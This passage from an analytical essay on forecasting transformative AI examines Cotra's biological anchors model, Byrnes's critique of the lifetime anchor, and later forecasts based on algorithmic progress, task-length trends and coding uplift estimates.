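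Cotra allows for something like this. She says that for ancestors with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She doesn't calculate how much more, and she doesn't lower her estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP even though she thinks engineers could easily improve on evolution. She hopes the two errors roughly cancel, and calls this an easy fudge.

Researchers search for the architecture of a designed system, and they can do much of that search on small models. GPT-3 apparently needed only one full training run, because OpenAI had worked out the settings from smaller experiments. Searching this way adds only a modest amount of compute, as long as the designs that work best at small scale also work best at large scale. If general intelligence needs a design whose advantages appear only in a very large model, testing each candidate would require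 a very large training run. Lin's objection would then apply to the neural-network anchors as well.

### Could a lifetime's computation be enough?

Cotra's estimates may also be too high. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that the lifetime anchor deserves more than 5% weight if human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is very different from today's neural networks, that people could understand, and that researchers will eventually discover. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions, but he uses them to test Cotra's reasons for dismissing the anchor.

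If they hold, the market argument fails, because no company can run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The thousands of lifetimes of data that current models need aren't relevant either, since an algorithm like the brain's should learn about as efficiently as a brain.

Byrnes also thinks Cotra's factor of a thousand counts the inefficiency of computers twice, because Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. On the hardware Byrnes considers, running at that speed takes about 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts, so the estimate includes a ten-thousandfold disadvantage in energy use.

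Byrnes expects the true factor to be below one. Simulating a ring of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm takes many operations, but a programmer who knows what the ring does can replace it with a single sine function. Byrnes thinks it plausible, meaning a chance of more than 25%, that training such a system would cost less than $10 million, and equally plausible that developers could have one within ten years of understanding the algorithm.

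Byrnes's argument is a good answer to most of Cotra's, but 10²⁴ FLOP is only the compute for running the right learning algorithm once. It doesn't include the search for that algorithm, which evolution carried out over hundreds of millions of years. Researchers might find it quickly through neuroscience or mathematics, or never. So Byrnes's argument makes it more plausible that general intelligence could be trained with that little compute, but it doesn't show that this will happen soon.

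### Why 2050 came to look too late

Training runs had passed the lifetime figure by 2022, when Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime figure, or about half the 10²⁷ FLOP that Cotra reached by multiplying that figure by a thousand.

In the *Two-year update*, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would qualify as transformative. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI systems that made human researchers ten times faster would cut a ten-year task to one year.

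This also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, and that training this ability would require many long episodes of learning. A model that writes and tests code can speed up AI research without it. Some evidence pointed the other way. New language model results showed that the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of parameters, faster than she had assumed, and companies were slower to sell products based on these models than she had expected.

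The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had spent less time on than any other main part of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

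That is enough to move the date by more than a decade. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, the gain by 2025 was 3⁵, or 243, and Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP around 2030, compared with 2043 in the earlier example. Crox also got 2030 when he put the new figures into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model, which includes the effect of AI on AI research. But my calculation assumes the tripling continues, for a total gain of about 60,000-fold by 2030, while Cotra limited the gain for this anchor to a thousandfold. With that limit, the date is about 2034.

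*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also claims that progress has ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to judge a change during training, with the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. A model might learn mostly from short-horizon feedback and still complete long tasks. By the same arithmetic, effective compute in 2025 was also still about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP.

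### Forecasts from capability trends

Forecasters can now measure what AI systems do, which reduces their need for comparisons with biology. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolates the length of the tasks that models complete, which doesn't require an estimate of how many FLOP a brain performs. If task length doubles every 170 days, models will complete month-long tasks 80% of the time about four years later.

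In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecast combines trends in the length of coding tasks that models complete, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

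The group prefers uplift. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2 and that an automated coder would correspond to 20. He assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

This puts the automated coder in 2028, but the current value is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in a survey, while METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.04 would extend the 21 months to 44, even with the same doubling time.

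The other trends have weaknesses too, since nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to complete, and revenue depends on prices and on how much hardware a company devotes to customers. Kokotajlo gets nearly the same date from all three methods and takes this as some reason for confidence, but the forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views. Their dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

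The AI Futures model still uses compute to project how fast capabilities will grow, but the forecasters now infer the amount required from capability trends instead of from comparisons with brains. They also present results on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, partly because they increasingly doubt that training compute alone determines what a model can do. In the update, the best score is 161 and rising by 15 points a year.

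Capability trends start from what current methods can already do, and they can't show whether those methods will level off before reaching general intelligence. The evolution anchor was meant to avoid this limitation. A physical ceiling would still be useful if current methods did level off, provided that engineers could carry out the search it describes.

### Passing a budget without success

When training runs use more compute than a budget without producing general intelligence, they show that the budgeted amount wasn't enough with the designs, data and training methods developers used. This counts against the claim that current methods learn as efficiently as a child. It hardly affects Byrnes's claim, because no developer has run the algorithm he has in mind.

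How far a forecaster should adjust after failed runs depends on how much probability they had given that budget. Suppose failed runs rule out half of the lifetime anchor's probability. Cotra gave that anchor 5%, so she would remove 2.5 percentage points and scale up the rest to total 100%. The lifetime anchor would fall to about 2.6%, and the evolution anchor would rise only from 10% to 10.3%. Passing 10³⁴ FLOP without success would matter much more, because most of her probability lies around or below that level.

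A training run that passed the ceiling would need to be interpreted with the same care. If a language model trained on text with 10⁴¹ FLOP still lacked general intelligence, that would be strong evidence against training on text as a way to produce it. It wouldn't test whether simulated evolution works, because the run wouldn't simulate animals, mutation or selection.
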